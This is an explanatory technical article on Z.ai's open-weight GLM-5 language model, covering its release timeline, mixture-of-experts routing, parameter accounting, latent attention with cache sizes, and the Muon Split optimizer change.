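# GLM-5: architecture, training and hardware compatibility

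## What GLM-5 is and the background needed to follow it

GLM-5 is a large language model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026 with open weights, which means that anyone can download the 744 billion numbers that make up the model and run it on their own machines. Z.ai built it mainly for programming and for agent work, in which a model carries out a long task by planning, using tools such as a web search or a command line, and continuing from the results. It accepts and produces only text.

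Z.ai grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). It started in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a name still used in China, and adopted Z.ai as its international brand in July 2025. GLM stands for General Language Model. The company's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, about a month before GLM-5 came out. A year earlier, the US Commerce Department had added the company to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to the organisations on it. This cuts Z.ai off from Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, so the question of which hardware GLM-5 relies on has some political significance.

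Sources differ by a day on GLM-5's release date. *New Released*, Z.ai's list of its launches, gives 12 February. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, cites records from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, that date the download page to 11 February. *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, also gives the 11th. The time difference with Beijing may explain the discrepancy. The model card, *GLM-5*, is the descriptive page Z.ai posted with the weights, and it lists the MIT licence. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's limits as 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 128,000 of output.

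On 6 February 2026, a free model labelled "Pony Alpha", with no maker named, appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. According to the Hugging Face article, it processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the technical report that Z.ai published later that month, confirms that Pony Alpha was GLM-5 and gives a preliminary count of users' guesses: 25% for Claude Sonnet 5, 20% for DeepSeek, 10% for Grok and the rest for GLM-5. About 45% of the guesses were therefore correct, which is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that the feedback was unbiased because nobody could see the brand. Under certain prompts the model gave its name as GLM, and the label was also a hint, since 2026 is the Year of the Horse.

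### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.4

GLM-5 was Z.ai's newest flagship for less than two months. The table shows where it fits in the company's model line. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once.

| Date | Model | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | One model for reasoning, coding and agent work |
| 30 September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Coding update with a context window of 200,000 tokens |
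| 22 December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Further gains in coding and multi-step tasks; GLM-5's direct predecessor |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | New base model with about twice GLM-4.5's parameters |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Version for agent runs of up to eight hours |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Context window of one million tokens |
| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | More training on GLM-5.2's base, for coding and for finding security flaws |
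| 26 August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Smaller model that also accepts images |
| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | First GLM flagship with looped layers; also accepts images |

Most of these dates come from *New Released*. It lists GLM-5.3 under 18 August, while SemiAnalysis dates the announcement to 14 August, possibly because the model came out in steps. SiliconANGLE reported that only subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use it at launch. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* covers that delay and a second anonymous preview on OpenRouter, in which a model labelled "Ox Alpha" turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash.

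GLM-5.4 changes the design more than readers might expect from its version number. It loops one group of layers, running them several times for each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters, according to Z.ai's explanation quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026). The model also has image input and a million-token context window, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai released it to subscribers first. Other developers could call it from their own programs from 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). At launch, Z.ai had not published the weights but said it would do so after "necessary safety hardening".

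GLM-5 is now ten months old, and several newer versions have followed it. In *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, 吕 (2026) reports for the business outlet Yicai that Z.ai's management expects to launch GLM-5.5 in December 2026 with about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the existing base model.

### The basic concepts

GLM-5 has a fixed vocabulary of 154,880 tokens. A common word such as "house" may be a single token, while "unbelievably" may take three ("un", "believ", "ably"). The model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next in the text. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

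The model turns the input into those probabilities through a very long chain of arithmetic with **parameters**, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. For example, a and b are the two parameters of the straight line y = ax + b. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters.

Most of them sit in a stack of **transformer layers**. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which in GLM-5 is a list of 6,144 numbers, and each layer adjusts that vector in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In the phrase "river bank", attention can add information about "river" to the vector for "bank", and the feed-forward network can then build on the meaning "shore" rather than "lender".

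**Attention** itself is a weighted average. Each token produces three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which gives one score for each, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = softmaxⱼ(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights. If only two tokens matter, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the output is 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₂. Attention takes a lot of computation because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, and one of 200,000 tokens has 20 billion. Much of GLM-5's design is an attempt to avoid that growth.

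The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in the **KV cache** instead of recomputing them. GLM-5's main attention step stores a compressed version, with 576 numbers per token in each layer. A single conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 58 million numbers per layer. The older attention design that Zeng and colleagues use for comparison stores 2,048 numbers per token, so the same conversation would take up about 205 million per layer.

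The **context window** limits how much text the model can work with at once. GLM-5's window of about 200,000 tokens holds perhaps 150,000 English words, the length of a long novel. If an agent's record of its work outgrows the window, the software has to drop or shorten part of the record before the model can continue.

In a **mixture of experts**, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. Most of GLM-5's layers have 256 experts and use eight of them for each token, plus one that every token passes through. The router may select different experts for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory, but the model uses only about 40 billion parameters to process each token.

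**Quantization** reduces the storage a model needs by using fewer bits for each parameter. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 744 billion parameters fill about 1,490 gigabytes. The 8-bit format FP8 halves that, and the 4-bit format INT4 reduces it to about 370 gigabytes, before some overhead. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so parameters have to be rounded. If the permitted values lie 0.05 apart, for example, a parameter of 0.184 becomes 0.20. Engineers have to test whether the model still works well after 744 billion small errors of this kind.

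### Training and serving

Training a model and serving it (running it for users) put different demands on hardware. If a training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after the first five words. The training software then calculates which way to adjust each parameter involved to raise that probability, and adjusts it slightly. It has to store the parameters, these adjustments, a running record of past adjustments and the intermediate results of the layers. For a model of GLM-5's size, this process covers trillions of tokens and runs on many chips that constantly exchange results.

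Serving doesn't change the parameters. The model just computes its probabilities and outputs "Paris". Memory goes mostly to the weights and the KV cache. Quantization greatly reduces the memory needed, and a single machine can be enough. Zeng and colleagues describe fitting GLM-5 onto one Huawei Atlas 800T A3 server, with most of the expert weights at 4 bits.

A chip that serves GLM-5 well may therefore not have been used to train it. Zeng and colleagues write that they adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips, but the work they describe is all for serving the model on Huawei's Ascend processors. They do not name the chips used for training. The Hugging Face article cites a Reuters report that Z.ai used only Huawei chips, but Z.ai has not confirmed this. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and serving somewhat less clear because it involves both: some machines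 run the model to produce attempts at a task while others update the parameters from the results.

### The training path in outline

Zeng and colleagues describe how Z.ai trained GLM-5 in stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token across 27 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers. Mid-training added about 1.5 trillion more, in sequences that grew to about 200,000 tokens, with a larger share of long documents, code repositories and records of agent runs. A short further round then switched the model to a selective form of attention that needs less computation. The resulting base model could continue text but was not yet an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trained it on example answers and example agent runs. Three rounds of reinforcement learning followed, in which the model generated its own attempts and training made high-scoring ones more likely.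 The first round was for reasoning in mathematics, science and code, the second for agent tasks such as repairing real software or searching the web, and the third for general qualities (accuracy, tone and good writing). Each round can damage what an earlier one achieved, so Z.ai finished with distillation, using saved versions of the model from earlier stages as teachers. The final model generated text, and training moved its probabilities on that text towards those of the teachers.

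### What Z.ai has published

Nearly all first-hand information about how GLM-5 was developed comes from Z.ai, and the technical report is the fullest source. Zeng and colleagues list the network's dimensions, the learning rates, the number of tokens in most stages and the reinforcement learning formulas, and they include experiments with attention designs that they rejected. They leave out the make and number of chips used for training and how long it took. They describe the training text only by type and by the filters they applied, which is far too little information to reconstruct it.

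The model card gives the licence, the headline sizes, a table of benchmark scores, and the commands for starting GLM-5 in common serving programs, but no release date. It overlaps heavily with the report, but GLM-5's score on Tool-Decathlon, a test of tool use, is 38.0 on the card and 39.2 in the report. The difference is small, but it is a reason to treat the decimals with some care.

Anyone can use the published weights to check the number of layers and experts against the stated design and to run the model on their own tests. The files contain only the final parameters, with no record of the text or hardware used in training.

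## A mixture of experts with 744 billion parameters

GLM-5 has 78 transformer layers. In the first three, every token goes through one ordinary feed-forward network. The other 75 layers have 256 experts each, and the experts in all 75 layers make up about 97% of the model's parameters.

### One token's path through a layer

When a token such as "bank" comes out of the attention step, its vector h of 6,144 numbers goes to the router. The router is a small matrix with one row of 6,144 weights for each expert. Multiplying row rᵢ with h gives a single number for expert i, and the sigmoid function turns that number into a score between 0 and 1:

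sᵢ = sigmoid(rᵢ·h), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid computes each expert's score separately. With softmax, the function that attention uses, a high score for one expert would lower the scores of all the others.

Oakland University's *Mixture of Experts (GLM-5)*, an interactive teaching page, demonstrates the remaining steps with eight experts instead of 256. The software adds a small correction bᵢ to each score and picks the experts with the highest sums, which in GLM-5 means the top eight. It then drops the corrections and uses the original scores to decide how much each chosen expert counts:

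gᵢ = 2.5 × sᵢ / (sum of the eight chosen scores)

output = S(h) + Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(h)

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of a chosen expert, and S(h) is the output of the shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the scores. The factor 2.5 is a fixed setting in the model's configuration file, a copy of which is on Hugging Face. The layer adds the combined output to the token's vector and passes the result to the next layer, where a different router chooses from its own 256 experts.

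As a smaller example, suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. Experts A, B, C and D score 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20, and B has a correction of −0.10 while the others have none. B's sum drops to 0.50, so the software picks A and C and does not run B or D for this token. The weights of A and C are 2.5 × 0.90/1.45 = 1.55 and 2.5 × 0.55/1.45 = 0.95, and the output is S(h) + 1.55A(h) + 0.95C(h).

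An expert is a small network made of three matrices. Two of them each shrink the token's vector from 6,144 numbers to 2,048. The expert applies the SiLU function, which damps negative entries, to one of the shorter vectors, then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The third matrix expands the result back to 6,144 numbers. Training determines what each expert responds to, and nobody assigns it a subject, despite the name.

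Z.ai took this type of router from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with one simplification. *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm*, a documentation page for a programming competition, describes a step that sorts the experts into groups, discards the groups with low scores and chooses from the rest. GLM-5's configuration sets the number of groups to one, so this step has no effect. Any eight of the 256 experts can run together, which allows about 410 trillion combinations in each layer.

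### Keeping the load even

Routing can easily become uneven. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, scores higher and then receives still more, while the others hardly learn. Uneven routing also wastes hardware, because engineers usually place the experts on different chips, and the chip with the busiest expert finishes last while the other chips sit idle. With a perfectly even load, each of GLM-5's experts would handle 8/256 of the tokens in its layer, or about 3%.

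An older remedy for uneven use of experts adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. But this penalty can move parameters away from the values that predict text best. For GLM-4.5, Z.ai mainly relied on the corrections bᵢ instead. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on that model, calls this method "loss-free balance routing". During training, the software counts how many tokens each expert receives, then lowers the correction of an overused expert by a fixed amount and raises that of an underused one.

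Z.ai set the amount to 0.001 for the first 15 trillion tokens of GLM-4.5's training and to zero after that. A hundred steps in the same direction add up to 0.1, which was enough to replace expert B with expert C in the example above. The software ignores the corrections when it weights the outputs, so they affect which experts run but not how much each one counts.

The corrections even out the load over a whole batch of training text, but most of the tokens in one long program in a rare language might still go to the same few experts. To prevent such extreme cases, Z.ai kept a small penalty for imbalance within a single sequence, with a weight of 0.0001 in the loss.

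In the technical report *GLM-5*, Zeng and colleagues describe no new balancing method. They list the learning rates they changed and write that the other training settings are the same as GLM-4.5's. The configuration file supports this, since it specifies sigmoid scores and a selection method labelled "noaux_tc", where "noaux" stands for no auxiliary loss. If the limit of 15 trillion tokens also carried over, the corrections stopped changing a little over halfway through GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens. The later models still include the corrections. The Hugging Face page *GLM 5.3* lists a router's correction values among the parts of that model that Z.ai did not convert to 8 bits.

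Neither technical report gives the number of tokens each expert received, so how well the balancing worked is an open question. Someone with enough hardware could measure the balance on a given body of text by running the published weights and counting the tokens sent to each expert.

### Fewer and wider layers than GLM-4.5

The table shows the main dimensions that Zeng and colleagues give for the two models. An attention head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel.

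| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 355 billion | 744 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 40 billion |
| Dense layers (no experts) | 3 | 3 |
| MoE layers | 89 | 75 |
| Additional layers for multi-token prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden size (numbers in a token's vector) | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Inner width of a dense layer | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Inner width of an expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
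| Experts per MoE layer | 160 | 256 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 96 | 64 |
| Vocabulary | 151,552 | 154,880 |

GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 have nearly the same architecture as GLM-4.5. A GLM-4.6 configuration file on Hugging Face has the same number of layers and experts and the same widths as GLM-4.5's file, but the maximum input grew from 131,072 tokens to 202,752. A Hugging Face page for a compressed copy of GLM-4.7 also lists 92 layers, 160 experts and a hidden size of 5,120. vLLM, a program for serving language models, runs all three with the same code. GLM-5 was therefore Z.ai's first flagship with a new architecture since GLM-4.5 in July 2025.

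The model doubled in size entirely because its layers are wider. Each MoE layer has 1.6 times as many experts as before, and each expert has 1.6 times as many weights. Even with 16% fewer MoE layers, the routed experts grew from a total of 336 billion parameters to 725 billion. Active parameters rose by only a quarter because each token still uses eight routed experts.

Zeng and colleagues say they chose the new shape to minimise the communication required by expert parallelism, which means placing different experts on different chips because no single chip has room for all of them. Suppose 32 chips each hold eight of a layer's experts. The eight experts for one token may then be on eight different chips, and the system has to send the token's vector to all of them and collect the results before the next layer can start. A pass through GLM-4.5's 89 MoE layers takes 178 such exchanges, one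 out and one back per layer, compared with 150 for GLM-5.

The amount of data hardly changes, because the vectors are longer. One copy of a token's vector sent out in every MoE layer comes to 89 × 5,120 = 455,680 numbers in GLM-4.5 and 75 × 6,144 = 460,800 in GLM-5. Any saving has to come from the fixed cost of each exchange, as a rough formula shows:

communication time ≈ number of exchanges × (fixed delay + data per exchange / transfer speed)

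GLM-5 incurs the fixed delay 16% less often for the same total data. Its experts also do a third more arithmetic for every number they receive, since their inner width is 2,048 instead of 1,536, so the chips have more work to do during each transfer. With layers shaped like GLM-4.5's, Z.ai would have needed about 190 of them to reach GLM-5's size, and more than twice as many exchanges. The argument is sound, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how much time the new shape saved.

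The change partly reverses an earlier decision. Z.ai had made GLM-4.5 narrower and deeper than DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two other large Chinese models, because its researchers found that deeper models reasoned better. *GLM-4.5* reports this finding without the experiments behind it. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, a hidden size of 7,168 and 256 experts with an inner width of 2,048. GLM-5 has the same number and width of experts, but is still considerably deeper, with 78 layers.

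The base models' scores, measured before any fine-tuning, give mixed evidence on whether the loss of depth hurt performance. Zeng and colleagues report that GLM-5 scores lower than GLM-4.5 on two mathematics tests, with 68.8 against 79.4 on GSM8K (school word problems) and 56.4 against 61.0 on MATH (competition problems). It scores slightly higher on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and improves from 78.1 to 87.0 on the coding test EvalPlus. The training text and the attention design also changed, so these scores can't isolate the effect of depth. A fair test would train a deeper model and a wider one of equal size on the same text, but Z.ai has published no such comparison for GLM-5. Z.ai has since added depth again with GLM-5.4's looped layers.

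### Where the 744 billion parameters are

Most of GLM-5's 744 billion parameters are in its experts. Each expert has three matrices of 6,144 × 2,048 weights, or 37.7 million weights in total. With 256 experts in each of 75 layers, that makes 724.8 billion. The table adds the other parts, using the dimensions in the configuration file on Hugging Face. The indexer is a small network that selects which earlier tokens the attention mechanism uses, and the MTP (multi-token prediction) layer predicts several tokens ahead.

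| Part | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 75 × 256 × 37.7 million | 724.78 | 22.65 |
| Shared experts | 75 × 37.7 million | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Routers | 75 × 256 × 6,144 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Feed-forward networks of the dense layers | 3 × 3 × 6,144 × 12,288 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Attention | 78 × 165.0 million | 12.87 | 12.87 |
| Indexers | 78 × 9.4 million | 0.73 | 0.73 |
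| Subtotal: the 78 layers | | 742.01 | 39.88 |
| Embedding and output matrices | 2 × 154,880 × 6,144 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Subtotal: everything except the MTP layer | | 743.91 | 40.83 |
| MTP layer | one more MoE layer and a joining matrix | 9.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 753.86 | 41.42 |

The embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up only one of these vectors to start processing a token. The model uses the whole output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. So only half of the 1.90 billion parameters in the two matrices count as used.

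The table's total for the stated design agrees with the published files. SemiAnalysis reports 753,864,139,008 values in Z.ai's checkpoint, the set of files with the trained weights. Adding the table's total to the roughly 1.2 million small values it leaves out, mostly scaling factors inside the layers, gives exactly this number. The count also holds for GLM-5.1, since SemiAnalysis found its configuration identical apart from a software version number.

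The figure of 744 billion matches the subtotal of 743.91 billion, which includes the embedding and output matrices but leaves out the MTP layer. According to the caption above the dimensions in Z.ai's technical report, the count includes the MTP layer and leaves out the two matrices, which would give 752 billion. That rule does work for GLM-4.5, whose published dimensions give 355.2 billion. The same caption appears in the *GLM-4.5* report, so Z.ai may have copied it and counted GLM-5 differently. The two counts for GLM-5 differ by only about 1%, and the model is slightly more than twice the size of GLM-4.5 under either rule.

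It is less clear which counting rule gives the 40 billion active parameters. The 78 layers alone use 39.9 billion, and the caption's rule gives 40.5 billion. The rule that produces 744 billion gives 40.8 billion, which would normally round to 41. Most of the increase over GLM-4.5 comes from the experts. The eight chosen experts and the shared expert use 25.5 billion parameters per token, up from 18.9 billion. Attention uses about 13 billion in both models.

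### Other figures in circulation

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*, gives 744 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones, the best figures to quote for the main model. Pages that list 754 billion are also correct, because they include the 10 billion parameters of the MTP layer in the model files. That layer takes up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

Some articles instead give 745 billion total and 44 billion active parameters. *Zhipu AI Launches GLM-5*, by wildcatqz, is one example, though its summary correctly lists 256 experts with eight active. The total is a harmless approximation, but 44 billion active parameters can't be right for the released model. Even counting the entire embedding matrix and the MTP layer as active gives only 42.4 billion. It is unclear where the 44 billion figure comes from.

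GLM-4.7 has a similar discrepancy. *GLM-4.7*, a page from the cloud provider immers.cloud, lists 358 billion parameters, although the model's dimensions match those of the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5. Including the embedding and output matrices raises the sum to 356.8 billion. A second copy of both matrices for the MTP layer would raise it to 358.3 billion, so the checkpoint may well store them twice.

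Zeng and colleagues have caused confusion by giving inconsistent layer counts for GLM-5. They give 80 in the text, but their list of dimensions has three dense layers, 75 MoE layers and one MTP layer, 79 in all. The configuration file has 78 without the MTP layer, as does NVIDIA's *GLM-5 / GLM-5.1 (MoE + DSA)*, a documentation page for its own software. The 80 is probably rounded, because two more MoE layers would add almost 20 billion parameters, more than the checkpoint's size allows. The model directory ApX nevertheless lists 80 layers. It also gives the experts a total of 40 billion parameters, which is the active count for the whole model. The experts hold about 18 times that many.

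## Latent attention and multi-token prediction

To generate a token, GLM-5 has to read its active weights and the stored attention data of earlier tokens. Two parts of its design reduce the amount of data it reads per token. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2 in 2024, shrinks the stored attention data. The multi-token prediction (MTP) layer lets one pass through the main model produce more than one token.

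### How MLA stores a token

Each attention layer in GLM-5 has 64 heads. If every head stored its own key and value, with 256 numbers in each, the KV cache would hold 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. GLM-4.5 keeps its cache smaller with grouped-query attention (GQA). Its 96 heads form eight groups of 12, and the heads in each group share one key and one value of 128 numbers each. The cache holds 8 × 2 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer.

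MLA lets every head have its own keys and values but stores only a compressed vector from which the layer can compute them. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. With GLM-5's sizes, and with h as the token's vector of 6,144 numbers, they become:

c = Dh (512 numbers)

p = rotate(Ph) (64 numbers)

kᵢ = (Aᵢc, p) and vᵢ = Bᵢc

The matrix D compresses h into the latent vector c. For head i, the matrix Aᵢ expands c into 192 of the key's 256 numbers, and Bᵢ expands c into a value of 256 numbers. The remaining 64 numbers of the key are the position part p, which all heads share. The cache stores only c and p, a total of 576 numbers. Training sets D, the Aᵢ and the Bᵢ together, so the model learns which information about a token to keep.

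The position part is separate because of how GLM-5 represents word order. It rotates pairs of numbers in queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the score of two tokens reflects the distance between them. Without rotation, a layer can compute scores directly from the compressed vectors:

qᵢ·(Aᵢc) = (Aᵢᵀqᵢ)·c

For example, let c = (2, 1), and let A expand it to (2, 1, 3) by appending the sum of its two numbers. The query (1, 2, 1) then gives a score of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Applying Aᵀ to the query gives (2, 3), and (2, 3)·(2, 1) is also 7. The software can therefore transform the query once and compare it with every stored c, instead of expanding thousands of keys. If the keys from Aᵢ were rotated too, the query would need a different transformation for every distance, and this shortcut would fail.

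The layer handles the values in the same way, averaging the stored vectors c and applying Bᵢ once to the result. During training and prefill, when the model processes many tokens together, expanding the keys and values in full takes less compute.

The model also computes queries from a compressed vector of 2,048 numbers, which it expands to 256 numbers per head. This doesn't affect the cache, because the model needs each query only once. DeepSeek compressed the queries to save memory during training.

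Sources list different head sizes for GLM-5 because some count only part of the head. According to SemiAnalysis, the configuration file gives the full size as 256, of which 192 numbers are without position and 64 with it. NVIDIA's documentation lists only the 64, while Zeng and colleagues list only the 192 for queries and keys.

### How much memory the cache needs

At two bytes per number, GLM-5's cache grows by 576 × 2 × 78 = 89,856 bytes per token, or about 90 KB. The table compares this with GLM-4.6, which has the same attention dimensions as GLM-4.5 but a context window as long as GLM-5's. The middle row shows what GLM-5 would need if it had kept the older attention design.

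| | Numbers per token and layer | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 202,752 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 2,048 | 92 | 377 KB | 76.4 GB |
| GLM-5's layers with GQA | 2,048 | 78 | 319 KB | 64.8 GB |
| GLM-5 with MLA | 576 | 78 | 90 KB | 18.2 GB |

The cache is about 4.2 times smaller. Most of the saving comes from MLA, and having fewer layers contributes a factor of 1.2. With separate keys and values for all 64 heads, the cache for one full context window would take up more than a terabyte. These figures exclude the caches of the MTP layer and the sparse-attention indexer.

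When the model runs on several chips, the advantage depends on how the software divides the work. Engineers often split a layer's heads among the chips. With eight chips, each can store one of GLM-4.6's eight key-value groups, or about 47 KB per token. GLM-5's heads all read the same compressed vector, so every chip needs a copy of the full 90 KB. Data-parallel attention avoids this duplication by assigning whole conversations to different chips, and Zeng and colleagues used it for this reason in reinforcement learning.

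### The Muon optimizer and MLA

DeepSeek had found that MLA performs about as well as standard attention with separate keys and values for every head. In Z.ai's first experiments, however, MLA scored below GQA with eight groups (GQA-8). Zeng and colleagues traced the gap to how their optimizer, Muon, updates the weights.

An optimizer turns the results of a training step into changes to the parameters. For each weight matrix, training produces a matrix G, the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Muon averages it with earlier gradients into a matrix M. A few directions usually dominate such a matrix, and subtracting M directly would change the weights a lot along those directions and hardly at all along the others. Muon evens this out by **orthogonalizing** M:

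M = UΣVᵀ → UVᵀ

Here U and V contain the directions, and Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon removes Σ, which sets every nonzero strength to 1. If M has strengths of 10 and 0.1 along two directions, the update moves the weights equally far along both.

Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with the Newton–Schulz method, which takes a few rounds of matrix multiplication. In its simplest version, each round turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The technical report *GLM-4.5* specifies five rounds and a momentum of 0.95, which determines how much weight earlier gradients get. Z.ai used Muon for nearly all of that model's parameters because it sped up training and worked with larger batches. GLM-5 uses the same settings.

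Z.ai's original recipe stacked the matrices of all heads and orthogonalized the stack, so each head's update depended on the other heads' gradients. Suppose two heads each have a single row of weights, with gradients (10, 0) and (0.1, 0). Orthogonalizing the stack gives updates of about (1, 0) and (0.01, 0), so the second head hardly learns. Orthogonalizing each row separately gives (1, 0) for both.

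**Muon Split** divides the matrices that expand queries, keys and values into one matrix per head and orthogonalizes each one separately. According to Zeng and colleagues, this lets the weights of different heads change at different scales, because the size of one head's update no longer depends on the gradients of the others.

The shapes of the matrices suggest why MLA was harmed more than GQA, although Zeng and colleagues don't make this argument. Stacking the 64 key matrices Aᵢ gives a matrix with 12,288 rows but only 512 columns, so it has at most 512 independent directions. That averages eight per head, although a single head's matrix can have 192. In GLM-4.5, the stacked key matrix has 1,024 rows and 5,120 columns, so the rows from all the heads can be independent.

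Zeng and colleagues compared four versions on BBH, GSM8K, RACE (reading comprehension from English exams) and HumanEval (short Python programs). Z.ai chose MLA-256, the version with larger heads, for GLM-5.

| | RACE | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-8 | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 | 54.8 |
| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 | 51.6 |
| MLA with Muon Split | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 53.4 |
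| MLA-256 with Muon Split | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 | 53.8 |

Muon Split closes a little over half of the average gap between MLA and GQA-8 but lowers the GSM8K score, so Zeng and colleagues are somewhat generous in concluding that it brings MLA level with GQA-8. With Muon Split, MLA-256 equals GQA-8 on RACE and practically equals it on GSM8K, but is still 2.0 points behind on BBH and 1.9 behind on HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 1.9-point gap is about three programs and could be chance. BBH is much larger, so its gap is harder to dismiss.

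It's also unclear how well the result applies to the full model. Zeng and colleagues don't say how large the test models were or how long they were trained. All four score far below the GLM-5 base model's 68.8 on GSM8K, so they were probably smaller or trained on much less text.

Z.ai observed one benefit of Muon Split at full scale. GLM-5's attention scores stayed stable throughout pre-training without clipping. Attention computes these scores from queries and keys, and they can grow during training until nearly all the weight falls on one token, which makes training unstable. GLM-4.5 normalised its queries and keys to prevent this.

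### Other tests of splitting by head

The idea of splitting Muon's updates by head predates GLM-5. *The Polar Express* (2025), a paper on faster orthogonalization, proposed it mainly to save time, since many small matrices can be faster to process than one large one. In its test, splitting also reduced the final loss slightly, from 3.59 to 3.55.

Two later studies had less success with splitting by head. *Dion3* (2026), which develops a related optimizer, reports higher losses throughout training when ordinary attention matrices were split this way. It still calls the choice "principled", because attention computes each head separately, and accepts that splitting works well for GLM-5. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Splitting by head gave a lower loss early on,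 but the unsplit version finished lower, at 3.2780 against 3.2799. The best result, 3.2722, came from an intermediate setting that orthogonalized the queries and keys in random groups of six heads.

Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal with a bound on how much one training step is guaranteed to reduce the loss. Splitting has the better guarantee when

Σᵢ‖Gᵢ‖ − ‖G‖ > (βη/2)(Σᵢrᵢ − r)

Here ‖G‖ is the sum of the singular values of the full gradient, and r is the number of its independent directions. ‖Gᵢ‖ and rᵢ are the same quantities for one head or group of heads, η is the learning rate, and β is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. The left side measures the additional progress from giving each head its own update. The right side is the penalty for taking a larger step overall, which can overshoot. In the idealised case, the gradients have nearly as many independent directions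 as rows, and the right side is close to zero. In practice, noise and the approximate orthogonalization increase the penalty.

MLA is far from that idealised case. For the stacked key matrix, Σᵢrᵢ can reach 12,288, while r can't exceed 512. The formula would predict a large penalty for splitting, but it assumes that both versions use the same learning rate without rescaling. Z.ai rescales Muon's updates to a fixed typical size, so the bound doesn't directly apply to GLM-5. None of these studies tested MLA, so Z.ai's own comparison is the most relevant evidence. A longer test would be useful because the early lead disappeared in GPT-2 Small.

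### Fewer heads with more numbers each

MLA saves memory but requires more computation at each step of decoding, the phase in which the model generates its answer. With the shortcut described above, a head compares its transformed query with all 576 stored numbers of an earlier token, then uses 512 of them for the average. This takes 1,088 multiplications for each earlier token, compared with 256 for a GQA head whose key and value have 128 numbers each.

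The amount of work in this calculation depends on the number of heads but not their size, because the stored vector always has 576 numbers. Z.ai therefore enlarged each head from 192 to 256 numbers and removed a third of the heads. This lowers the work per stored token from 96 × 1,088 = 104,448 multiplications to 64 × 1,088 = 69,632. GLM-4.5's attention needs 96 × 256 = 24,576, so GLM-5 still does 2.8 times as much arithmetic in each layer for every earlier token it reads. Sparse attention limits how many tokens it reads.

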